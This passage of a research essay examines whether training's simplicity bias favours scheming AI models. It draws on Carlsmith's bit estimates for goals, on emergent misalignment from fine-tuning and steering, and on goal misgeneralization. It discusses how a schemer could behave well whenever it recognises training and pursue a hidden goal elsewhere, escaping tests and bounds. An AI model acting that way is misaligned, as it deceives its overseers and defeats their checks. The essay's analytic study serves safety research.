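| Toy English | perfect network at the start | 870 | 2,233 | 0% |
| | MDL | 414 | 2,232 | 2.0% |
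| | L1 | 1,215 | 2,209 | 12.6% |
| | L2 | 1,330 | 2,202 | 21.0% |
| | error only | 2,625 | 2,142 | 39.4% |

On the first language, the search that minimised error alone made the network 291 bits longer to save 44 bits on the training data. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of length in this code, the new network would be about 2^247 times less probable than the one it replaced, even after counting its better fit. The MDL search kept the network's length at 139 bits and roughly halved the length of the English network, with a small loss of accuracy.

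The MDL objective predictably keeps networks short, since it penalizes every bit. It is more informative that the standard objectives do not. The effect was much smaller when Abudy and colleagues allowed only the weights to change, with test losses at most 1.3 per cent above the optimum on the three simplest languages. When they trained the perfect networks for these three languages by gradient descent, with and without the standard penalties, the networks moved away from the perfect solution and did worse on test data. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) had already shown that, for one such language, the correct network is an optimum under MDL but not under the usual objectives, even with early stopping and other common remedies.

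The reason is that a perfect model of a language is rarely the best fit to a finite sample of it. If some strings happen to be overrepresented in the sample, a network can lower its training loss by learning those skewed frequencies, and gradient descent pushes it to do so. Any preference gradient descent has for simplicity was too weak to prevent this. But the networks in these experiments are tiny, and training started from the short solution instead of from random weights. The results therefore show that standard training doesn't minimise description length in this code, but they don't rule out a rough preference for short solutions when training starts from random weights, which is what the Boolean experiments measured.

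### How close training comes to MDL

The evidence closest to the claim that training selects short descriptions comes from networks that compute functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. There, each extra bit of Lempel–Ziv complexity roughly halves a function's probability, and SGD roughly reproduces this preference. In image classifiers, SGD matches random sampling to within about a factor of ten on small test sets, and MDL predicts which features networks learn if "simple" means quick to learn. Neither result measures program length. Researchers did measure the length of the whole network, using a code fixed in advance, in experiments on formal languages. In those experiments, ordinary training moved networks away from the shortest solution.

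These results make it likely that training is strongly biased toward functions that are simple in some sense. On the smallest problems, that sense is close to having low Kolmogorov complexity. The evidence is much weaker for large language models, because none of these studies compares the trained model with others that would have fit the same text equally well.

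## How many bits separate one goal from another

If the selection claim is true and training favours networks with short descriptions, that preference would apply to the whole network. The description of a capable network has to cover grammar, geography, arithmetic and everything else it has learned, and its goal is only a small part of this. Carlsmith estimated that having a simpler goal could shorten a schemer's description by at most about 50 bits, in a network with a trillion parameters.

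### The price of a goal

Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of simplicity, program length and the number of parameters used. The analysis mostly relies on the second, which doesn't depend on a choice of programming language and measures a resource that is limited during training.

Like Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith warns against using "simple" to mean only "probable". Training might be likely to produce some schemer because many are possible, even if no schemer is simpler than an honest model.

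Carlsmith first estimates an upper limit on how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would save 999,999 parameters by leaving honesty out of its goal, or about a millionth of the network.

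Even this is too generous, because a schemer also has to know what honesty is to pass for an honest model. Both kinds of model therefore need bits to represent the concept, and the comparison depends on how many extra bits it takes to make a concept guide behaviour once the model has it. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but it isn't obvious that someone who understands both needs more brain capacity to pursue one than the other.

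Hubinger describes such a goal as a pointer. The part of the network that holds the goal contains something like "go for that", where "that" refers to a concept stored elsewhere. A pointer to a complicated concept needn't be longer than a pointer to a simple one, because it only has to locate the concept.

Pointers could still differ in length. Carlsmith imagines a numbered database of concepts, with pleasure in 15th place and *wabi-sabi* in 125,355th. Writing 15 in binary takes 4 bits, and writing 125,355 takes 17. If the intended goal were number 12,634 and some goal that motivates scheming were among the first hundred, the schemer's pointer would take at most 7 bits instead of 14. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to make the simplicity argument, since a schemer can have whichever scheming-motivating goal is easiest to point at.

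The size of the database also limits the possible saving. If a model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, each can have its own 50-bit string, so pointers in an efficient code average at most 50 bits. Carlsmith assumes that the simplest non-scheming goal has a pointer of about average length and allows one parameter for each bit. On these assumptions, choosing a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

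Hubinger agrees with much of this. In a comment Carlsmith published, Hubinger said that goals will essentially always be pointers into the world model, and that the internally aligned model, with its values written out in full, is mostly a teaching device. If so, the intended goal is also a pointer, and the saving can't be as large as the thousands of bits it might take to write out human values.

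Experiments with very small updates suggest that redirecting a trained model can take few bits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to a model with 7 billion parameters. Training could change only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The model reached 91 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, within 5 per cent of full fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, worked best with updates of at least a million parameters.

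The method, TinyLoRA, also underlies the bounds in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. It approximates each frozen weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where V and U hold the matrix's main input and output directions and Σ holds their strengths. The correction is

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ,

where the P matrices are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. The correction can therefore only recombine directions that the matrix already uses, much as Carlsmith imagines training repurposing a concept that the model already has. Getting better at maths problems isn't the same as acquiring a new goal, but the result makes a price of tens or hundreds of bits for a goal more believable.

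### What fifty bits change

The network in the worked example compresses to 8,000 bits and has a certified error of 23.6 per cent. Adding 50 bits to its description raises the certified error by about 0.07 percentage points. Under a literal Solomonoff prior, the same 50 bits make the network 2^50 (about 10^15) times less probable.

The contrast is greater for a language model. A model with 12 billion parameters, at the 3 bits per parameter that Finzi and colleagues assume in their example, takes 36 billion bits, so 50 bits are one part in 720 million. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the extra bits would raise their bound by about two billionths of a nat per token. Rounding the weights raises it by about fifty million times as much. A compression bound therefore gives practically the same guarantee for a schemer and for an honest model that fits the training data equally well.

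The goal claim therefore holds only if training follows description length almost exactly. For this model, a deviation of one part in a hundred million would be 360 bits, much more than the difference between two goals. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD matched random sampling to within a factor of ten, or about 3 bits, and a 50-bit difference would be far larger than that. But they compared how networks labelled 100 images, and nobody has made a similar measurement for a language model. Belrose goes further and "would be shocked" if networks' bias towards simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. The experiments on Boolean functions suggest that this is too strong for very small networks, but they don't show that training a large network follows description length to within 50 bits in 36 billion.

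Even a perfect MDL learner would rarely choose between models based on the length of their goals. MDL counts a bit of model and a bit of data equally, so a goal that is 50 bits shorter offsets only 50 bits, or about 35 nats, of log loss over the entire training text. A model with the longer goal could make up the difference by predicting 50 tokens with certainty instead of giving each a probability of one half. At about 2 nats per token, the total loss on 240 billion tokens is about 480 billion nats, so the learner would choose the model with the longer goal if its loss were lower by more than about seven parts in a hundred billion.

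This comparison is less damaging for later stages of training. Carlsmith estimates the risk for goal-directed models trained on varied, long tasks, and Hubinger considers scheming unlikely in models that have only been pretrained. If the reward for a task is just pass or fail, two models with different goals could get the same score on every task. They would then fit equally well, and any preference between them would have to come from something other than fit.

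### When everything else is equal

A defender of the simplicity argument can reply that the size of the whole network is irrelevant. If two models share the same world model and search procedure, the billions of bits describing those parts cancel out. The few bits that differ can then determine which model training favors, as long as training is sensitive to so small a difference. Training also wouldn't have to follow description length so exactly, because any departure that affects both models equally cancels out.

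The arithmetic is right, and Hubinger's bit model relies on it. But it assumes that the rest of the network is the same whichever goal the model has. If a schemer needs different planning routines or habits of attention, these could add or save thousands of bits, and the length of the goal's description would no longer determine which model is simpler.

A recent experiment offers some support for the idea that small savings can matter. Models trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports this effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with low-rank adaptors of several sizes. The smallest adaptor caused the most misbehaviour outside coding, and the rate fell almost to zero as the adaptors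 grew. The researchers suggest that a small adaptor has too little capacity to build a dedicated circuit for insecure code, so training instead strengthens a general "misaligned persona" that the model already contains, which takes less capacity.

If that is right, severely restricting description length, by giving the adaptor very few parameters, can push a model towards a broadly bad disposition. However, the effect disappeared once the adaptor had more parameters, and the researchers didn't find it in a smaller model with 14 billion parameters. Ordinary training changes all the weights and imposes no such restriction, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the effect there. A misaligned persona is also not a schemer, since it misbehaves openly.

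The other good reply is that there are many possible scheming goals, and their probabilities add. Suppose every pointer takes 50 bits, so that no goal is simpler than any other, and that one concept in a thousand would make a workable goal for a schemer. With 2^50 concepts, there are about 2^40 such goals, or roughly a trillion. If each has the same prior probability as the one intended goal, the schemers together are a trillion times as likely. On this version of the argument, the 50-bit limit on any one goal does little to show that scheming is unlikely.

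But the example reaches its conclusion by counting goals and giving them equal weight, which is what Belrose and Pope object to. It no longer relies on any schemer being simple. Like Hubinger's bit model, it counts only one goal as acceptable. The 40-bit advantage is also easy to lose. It would disappear if scheming required 40 bits of extra machinery, which is the size of five characters of ordinary text or about thirteen parameters at 3 bits each.

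It is also hard to say which goals would have short pointers. Elsewhere, Hubinger and co-authors suggest that "minimise next-token prediction error" is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which is one reason they are relatively optimistic about pretraining. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objected that this reasoning, taken naively, implies deception would be much less likely if developers collected their text by a simple rule, such as taking every page linked from a sufficiently popular Reddit post. That seems implausible. Carlsmith doesn't see why predicting the next token should be a much simpler goal than getting reward. Disagreements like these could easily shift an estimate by more bits than the argument requires.

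### The rest of the schemer

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, observes that people who invoke simplicity usually mean the simplicity of the goal itself, not of all the weights used to pursue it. The difference matters for schemers because a schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and judge when to stop behaving well. Carlsmith argues that this reasoning could require extra parameters as well as extra time. Hubinger would answer that any capable model already has general planning ability, which a schemer can apply to its own situation as it runs. It is unknown whether that ability is all a schemer needs, but only a little extra machinery would cancel a 50-bit saving on the goal.

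The same essay describes how simplicity could turn a schemer into a model that pursues reward for its own sake. If a schemer only ever pursues reward in training, it never uses the circuitry that would make it act differently in other circumstances, and removing that circuitry would make the network simpler. Simplicity may also favour a single general motive over many specific ones, but that helps reward-seekers as much as schemers.

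A schemer's long-term goal could have a shorter description than the short-term goal developers want, because, as Carlsmith points out, goals don't come with a time limit by default. A model trained to solve a maths problem within five minutes may want the problem solved, and making it indifferent to what happens after the five minutes might require extra machinery. On the other hand, training penalises a long-term goal whenever it gets in the way of the task. In Carlsmith's example, the model would be penalised for spending its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century.

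Taken literally, the simplicity argument also implies that schemers should have the simplest possible long-term goal, provided training selects strongly for simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter. Carlsmith supposes for illustration that this goal is "maximise hydrogen". A model trained to collect gold coins would then, oddly, end up with that goal even if hydrogen never came up in training. Most stories about scheming instead involve a goal related to the training task, such as collecting gold forever. If prominence in training makes a concept easier for a goal to refer to, that would favour task-related goals like this one, but it would also favour non-schemers that pursue the intended goal or the reward, since those are the most prominent of all.

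Strong selection for simple goals would also weaken the motive for scheming. A schemer behaves well partly to stop training from changing its goal, but this doesn't work if training keeps replacing the goal with simpler ones however the model behaves. Hubinger replied that a model might still behave well in case it turns out to be the one training favours. Carlsmith doubts that this reasoning would persuade a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest available.

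Finally, Carlsmith questions why training would prefer simple goals at all. A common explanation for a simplicity bias is that patterns in the real world tend to be simple, so a learner biased toward simplicity predicts well. That explains a bias in the network's beliefs, but unless there are objective moral truths, a network has no true goal to discover, so a preference for simple goals wouldn't make it more accurate. This removes one reason to expect the bias to extend to goals, but it doesn't show that the bias is limited to beliefs. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that networks with random weights favour simple functions before they have seen any data. A bias built into the architecture could apply to whatever the network computes, including the parts that steer its behaviour.

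### Whether a network has a separate goal

All these estimates assume that a network has a goal whose length one could in principle measure. Belrose and Pope argue that we shouldn't expect this. They call the assumption "goal realism", the view that an AI has an underlying goal that explains its behaviour. Their alternative, "goal reductionism", is that an AI learns many habits triggered by particular situations, and that a goal is a label people attach to the resulting pattern of behaviour. If so, the network would contain no separate 50-bit pointer to a goal.

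Belrose and Pope argue that a network with an interchangeable goal is less efficient, because it has to keep knowledge that would be useful for other goals and can't take shortcuts that work only for its present one. Training a whole network for one task also usually works better than assembling it from separate reusable parts. They therefore expect training to mix goals and abilities together. A commenter replied that evolution also shaped whole organisms at once, yet organisms are highly modular.

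Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit goal inside a system may not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many surgical plans, scores each with a classifier that estimates the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the safest. One could say its goal is to avoid lawsuits. But as the number of plans grows, the planner is more likely to pick one that exploits flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate, than one that plots against patients or lawyers. So searching harder for a high score need not make a system pursue a goal intelligently. It is less clear that this applies to a model that understands its situation and can check whether its plans would work.

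In a comment on the essay, Carlsmith answered that explicit goals do help explain human behaviour. For example, someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and understand that the flight will take them. If AI systems plan in this way, they have goals in a fairly strong sense. Carlsmith agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if they have goals only in a weak sense. Belrose later wrote that the essay wasn't meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. The remaining disagreement is whether such a goal is separate enough from the rest of the network to vary independently.

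Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, takes an intermediate position. In a "clean" system, one could replace the goal without changing anything else. In a "messy" one, goals, beliefs, skills and impulses are mixed together. People are partly messy, since they can plan for almost any task they are given but also reach for a biscuit without deciding to. Carlsmith suspects that AI systems around human level, and even somewhat beyond it, will be partly messy too.

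Messiness undermines the idea that everything except the goal cancels when a schemer is compared with a model that cares about the task itself. Carlsmith imagines two equally able workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and takes the job to earn money for animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Bob is probably worse at it, because compassion and disgust interfere however hard he tries. If schemers are at all like Bob, they will perform slightly worse in training than models that care about the task. A total difference of just 35 nats over all of pretraining would be enough to outweigh a 50-bit saving.

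A messy network would also be harder to turn into a schemer. SGD changes weights in small steps, each of which has to improve performance. Carlsmith thinks that probably no tiny change to a person's synapses could make someone who mostly wants to spend time with family care about the distant future instead. Carlsmith doesn't consider this decisive, because networks have so many weights that a gradual path may exist even if we can't imagine one. But if many parts of the network have to change together, the number of bits in the goal poorly predicts how easily training could produce a schemer.

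It is also hard to say where one goal ends and another begins. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) consider a mouse running through a maze towards some cheese. The mouse might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An observer can always add another condition to the description of its goal, and there is no general way to tell whether the shorter or the longer description is right. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. If they are right, the number of bits between two goals depends partly on how finely the observer chooses to describe them.

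Even if we don't go that far, behaviour is safer to compare. Belrose and Pope note that a change in goals that didn't affect behaviour in any possible situation would make no practical difference. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise treats motivations as a way of predicting what an AI will do, without assuming that any part of the network corresponds to them. A schemer and an honest model differ in what they would do given a real chance to gain power. A 50-bit pointer might be enough to specify that difference in a clean network, but in a messy one the difference could involve changes throughout the weights. Nobody knows how many bits those changes would take or which of the two models would need more.

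## What the bounds say about behaviour outside the training distribution

A compression bound limits only the average error on new samples from the distribution that produced the training data, and real chances to gain power are likely to be rare or absent in those data. Token-level bounds cover even less, because they keep the training contexts fixed. A schemer and an honest model could therefore satisfy the same bound, even one far tighter than any researchers have proved.

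### How rare a hidden difference has to be

Suppose an honest model never makes a mistake, and a second model behaves the same way except in one kind of situation, where it always does the wrong thing. If this kind of situation has probability q under the training distribution, the second model's true error is q. If it never occurs in the training set, both models have a training error of zero. Their bounds then differ only because the second model needs extra bits to recognise the situation and specify what to do in it.

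In the worked example with 50,000 images, an 8,000-bit network has a certified error of 23.6 per cent. If the second model takes 1,000 more bits, its certified error is 25.0 per cent. The bound holds for this model as long as the special situation makes up no more than a quarter of the distribution.

The situation has to be much rarer than that to stay out of the training data. If it occurs with probability q, the chance that 50,000 independent examples all miss it is (1 − q)^50,000, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about one in 17,000. A fault confined to a situation that rare would take up about 1/4,000 of the gap between the certified and the true error.

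An ordinary test has a similar limit. If a model passes n test cases without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a failure that occurs once in a billion requests, developers would need about three billion test requests. If the failure occurs only in situations that can't appear in the samples, for example because they depend on events after developers collected the data, no number of samples is enough to rule it out.

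The slack is also large for language models. The 2-bit version of LLaMA2-7B takes up about 14 billion bits, and Lotfi and colleagues computed its bound using 1.2 trillion tokens. The penalty in their formula is therefore about 6 per cent of the range of possible losses. If the training loss showed no problem, the bound would still allow the worst possible prediction on about 6 per cent of tokens, or about 76 billion tokens in a text of that length. Prediction error is also a poor measure of behaviour. The chat versions of LLaMA2, which Meta trained further for conversation, have looser bounds than the base versions because they are worse at predicting ordinary text.

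Even within the training distribution, a network with a low average error can fail often on one kind of input. In an experiment in *Distributional Generalization* (2020), about 3 per cent of the labels in a CIFAR-10 training set were wrong, and the errors were concentrated on cats, which were labelled as objects. The network fitted these labels perfectly. On new pictures it classified roughly 30 per cent of cats as objects, while other animals were largely unaffected. The mistakes on cats add only about three percentage points to the average error, which is the quantity the bounds limit.

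A network with a short description may have little room for a second, unrelated way of behaving, but the shorter model is more probable only if the selection claim is true. A network's behaviour in new situations therefore depends on its inductive bias, which researchers have studied by comparing networks that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere.

### Classifiers trained to fail

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, produced the badly generalizing networks that Belrose and Pope cite. They trained each network to minimise

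(1 − β) × loss on the training set + β × reversed loss on a poison set.

The poison set contains other examples from the same distribution, and the reversed loss is low when the network misclassifies them. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, an ordinary network and a poisoned one with the same architecture and starting weights both classified every training image correctly. But the ordinary network got 97.1 per cent of test images right, and the poisoned one got 28.2 per cent.

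To see why ordinary training avoids the bad solutions, Huang and colleagues measured how far they could move from each solution, in thousands of random directions, before the training loss rose above a threshold. On SVHN, the region around a good solution had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of the region around a bad one. In a network with 270,000 weights, a region only has to be 9 per cent wider in every direction to have about that many times the volume. They also trained an image classifier with 13 different optimisers, two of which don't use gradients, and it generalized well with all of them. They concluded that training finds good solutions largely because of the shape of the loss function, not because of SGD in particular.

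Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) complicate this account in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They confirmed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that poisoned solutions usually occupy less volume. But they also trained networks on larger sets of correctly labelled images and measured the volume of these solutions using only a small part of the data. These networks generalized much better than those trained on the small part alone, yet their volumes were also small. A preference for large volumes therefore steers training away from some of the best solutions as well as the worst. As data is added, the volumes of other solutions shrink faster, until the better solutions are among the largest. The measurements are rough because a few unusually flat directions can dominate an estimate. Also, on two smaller tasks, training didn't find the solutions with the largest volume.

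The poisoned classifiers are poor models of a schemer, because they fail on ordinary samples from the training distribution. Compression bounds apply to such failures. A network that fits every training image but gets 72 per cent of new ones wrong almost certainly takes at least 1.8 bits per training image to describe, by the counting argument for hypotheses with no training error. It has to store much of its information about the training set case by case. A schemer could follow one general rule and behave well on every ordinary sample. SGD's tendency to avoid poisoned solutions is therefore good evidence that it avoids memorisation, but only weak evidence that it avoids schemers.

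### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, so we can't use a bound on average reward over such levels to determine which of the two an agent has learned.

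Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitute goals that rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the intended goal. They didn't measure description length, though, and one of their results shows that it would be hard to apply. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The program for "yellow thing" isn't obviously shorter than the one for "line", so the choice probably reflects which feature the network learns more easily, as in Marty and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits.

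The CoinRun agents also had no single learned goal. Each consisted of an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. Counting the bits in "the agent's goal" would require choosing between the actor's goal and the critic's.

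Putting the coin in a random place on just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned the intended goal by continuing to train on the changed levels without receiving rewards there.

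The 2 per cent result is encouraging, because the agents could have kept going right and learned a few exceptions. It also shows that training can respond to differences much smaller than the slack in a typical bound. But adding such levels helps only if some of them reward the two goals differently. A schemer that recognised the levels as training would collect the coin wherever it was, and so earn the same reward as a model that wanted the coin. The CoinRun agents could not recognise training, so they show that training can produce an unintended goal, but not that it can produce a model that hides one.

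### Small changes with broad effects

Experiments on emergent misalignment give some idea of how many bits it takes to change a language model's behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code, and 6 per cent of the time on a broader set of 48 questions.

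The change can fit into a very small part of a network. A rank-one adaptor changes a weight matrix by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a single such adaptor on risky financial advice and produced broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B. The model's internal state at each token has 5,120 numbers, so an adaptor on a square matrix of that width has 10,240 numbers, or about 164,000 bits at 16 bits each. The model's 14 billion weights would take more than a million times as many bits at the same precision.

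The effect was also fragile. Training on safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment within about 40 examples and protect the model from further bad advice. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

A dictionary of the model's internal features allows a much shorter description. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into a few directions from a large fixed list. For Gemma 3 27B, the list had about 262,000 entries. One of these directions is normally active when someone tries to make the assistant "evil". Adding it to the model's activity produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning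 on harmful advice. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out, adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a bias term, so it counts as a change to the weights.

The same change in behaviour takes 32 bits to describe in one code and about 86,000 in another. The shorter code uses 18 bits to name one of the dictionary's 262,000 entries, 6 to identify the layer, and 8, which is plenty, to give the strength. But the receiver also needs the dictionary, which contains more than a billion numbers. Without it, one could send the direction itself, which is about 5,400 numbers, or 86,000 bits.

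It may be possible to specify such a direction in fewer bits without the dictionary. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave Qwen2.5-14B the same text after instructions that described the speaker as reckless and after instructions that described the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity lay largely in a few directions shared across four subjects, one of which was code. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. A receiver who already had the model could recompute the directions from the instructions and a short program.

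Reinforcement learning on maths problems can also work with tiny updates, such as the 13 numbers trained in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Supervised training of 13 numbers improved accuracy only about half as much. The paper suggests that the model already had the necessary knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tuned between one and eight numbers in models from four families by trying settings and counting correct answers. On average across the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this matched the final accuracy of standard reinforcement learning after about 2,000 attempted solutions, while standard reinforcement learning took 101,000. Each attempt was marked only as a pass or a fail, so the search received at most about 2,000 bits of feedback.

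These results make Carlsmith's estimate of 50 bits for a goal more plausible, provided the pretrained model already represents the alternative. They don't show that training is more likely to produce the bad alternative. Vetter and colleagues also subtracted some of the features from misaligned models, which brought the rate of bad answers down to about 1 per cent in one model. If a switch takes the same number of bits in both directions, its length is no reason to expect one setting over the other. A schemer also needs to behave well in training and differently elsewhere, and none of these experiments measured how many bits that takes.

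### Why training finds the broad solution

A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice about finance and otherwise stay the same. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that this narrow solution is harder to reach than the broad one of behaving badly in general, which is more efficient and more stable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find the narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule. None of their runs scored clearly better on general conduct with an equal or lower training loss. They tried this on only one model and one dataset, so a different method might still find the narrow solution.

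*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* proposes that small adaptors learn a general bad persona as a shortcut because their capacity is limited. Its results on insecure code fit this explanation, since low-rank adaptors gave 3.4 per cent misaligned answers and full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.3 per cent. However, full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice gave about 24 per cent, so extra capacity doesn't always lead to the narrow solution. Steering the network away from the misaligned direction during that training raised the rate to about 50 per cent, which the shortcut explanation wouldn't predict.

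Nadaf tested the same idea by removing the shared directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour of giving bad advice. The experiment therefore shows that both behaviours depended on these directions. It doesn't establish that the model would otherwise have learned only the bad advice.

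The fine-tuning experiments are some of the best evidence that a preference for economical solutions can affect a model's conduct, as the goal claim requires. But they concern economy relative to a pretrained model, and nobody has shown that the preference follows program length. They could also count against scheming. If training favours one disposition that applies everywhere, a model trained to behave well should tend to be good in general, not only during training. Hubinger could answer that a schemer also has one disposition everywhere, its long-term goal, and acts differently only because its circumstances change. The experiments can't settle the question, because they don't show which of these two dispositions would be the more general solution for a network.

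### What a compressed copy leaves out

The bound covers only the compressed copy, so it also gives developers no guarantee for the original network. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, tested how closely compressed copies match their originals. They trained 30 ImageNet networks for each setting and compared the most common label that each group of 30 gave to every test image. The table shows some of their results for the 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images.

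| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a different usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit numbers | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| half the weights removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The 8-bit copies lost only 0.22 percentage points of accuracy, yet their usual label differed on about 4 per cent of images. Some of this is probably noise. At the 5 per cent significance level the researchers used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would seem to change by chance, so the 58 classes that changed with 16-bit numbers are not evidence of an effect. The number of changed images is also nearly the same for 16 and 8 bits, which suggests that many were borderline cases. The losses from removing 90 per cent of the weights are too large to explain as noise.

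Across samples from all levels of weight removal, uncompressed networks correctly classified only 40 per cent of the affected images, compared with 77 per cent of all test images. People who examined a sample found that the affected images more often showed several objects or had a wrong or inadequate label. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression mainly harms performance on rare and atypical cases. Lotfi and colleagues' finding that language models lose memorised sequences before regular patterns is consistent with this conclusion.

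For ordinary inputs, developers can extend the certificate from the rounded copy to the original classifier by measuring how often the two disagree on new samples, which doesn't require correct labels. If they disagree on 4 per cent of samples, the original's error is at most four percentage points higher than the copy's. But this holds only for the distribution that supplied the samples. If a behaviour almost never appears there, rounding could remove it from the copy without visibly changing accuracy, and the certificate would then cover a model that lacks the behaviour developers were worried about.

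Rounding doesn't reliably remove bad behaviour either. Vetter and colleagues rounded the original weights of four models to 4 bits, then fine-tuned the models on harmful advice, and all four still became broadly misaligned. Those models misbehaved often enough for a short test to catch them, whereas a schemer might misbehave only in situations that no test includes.
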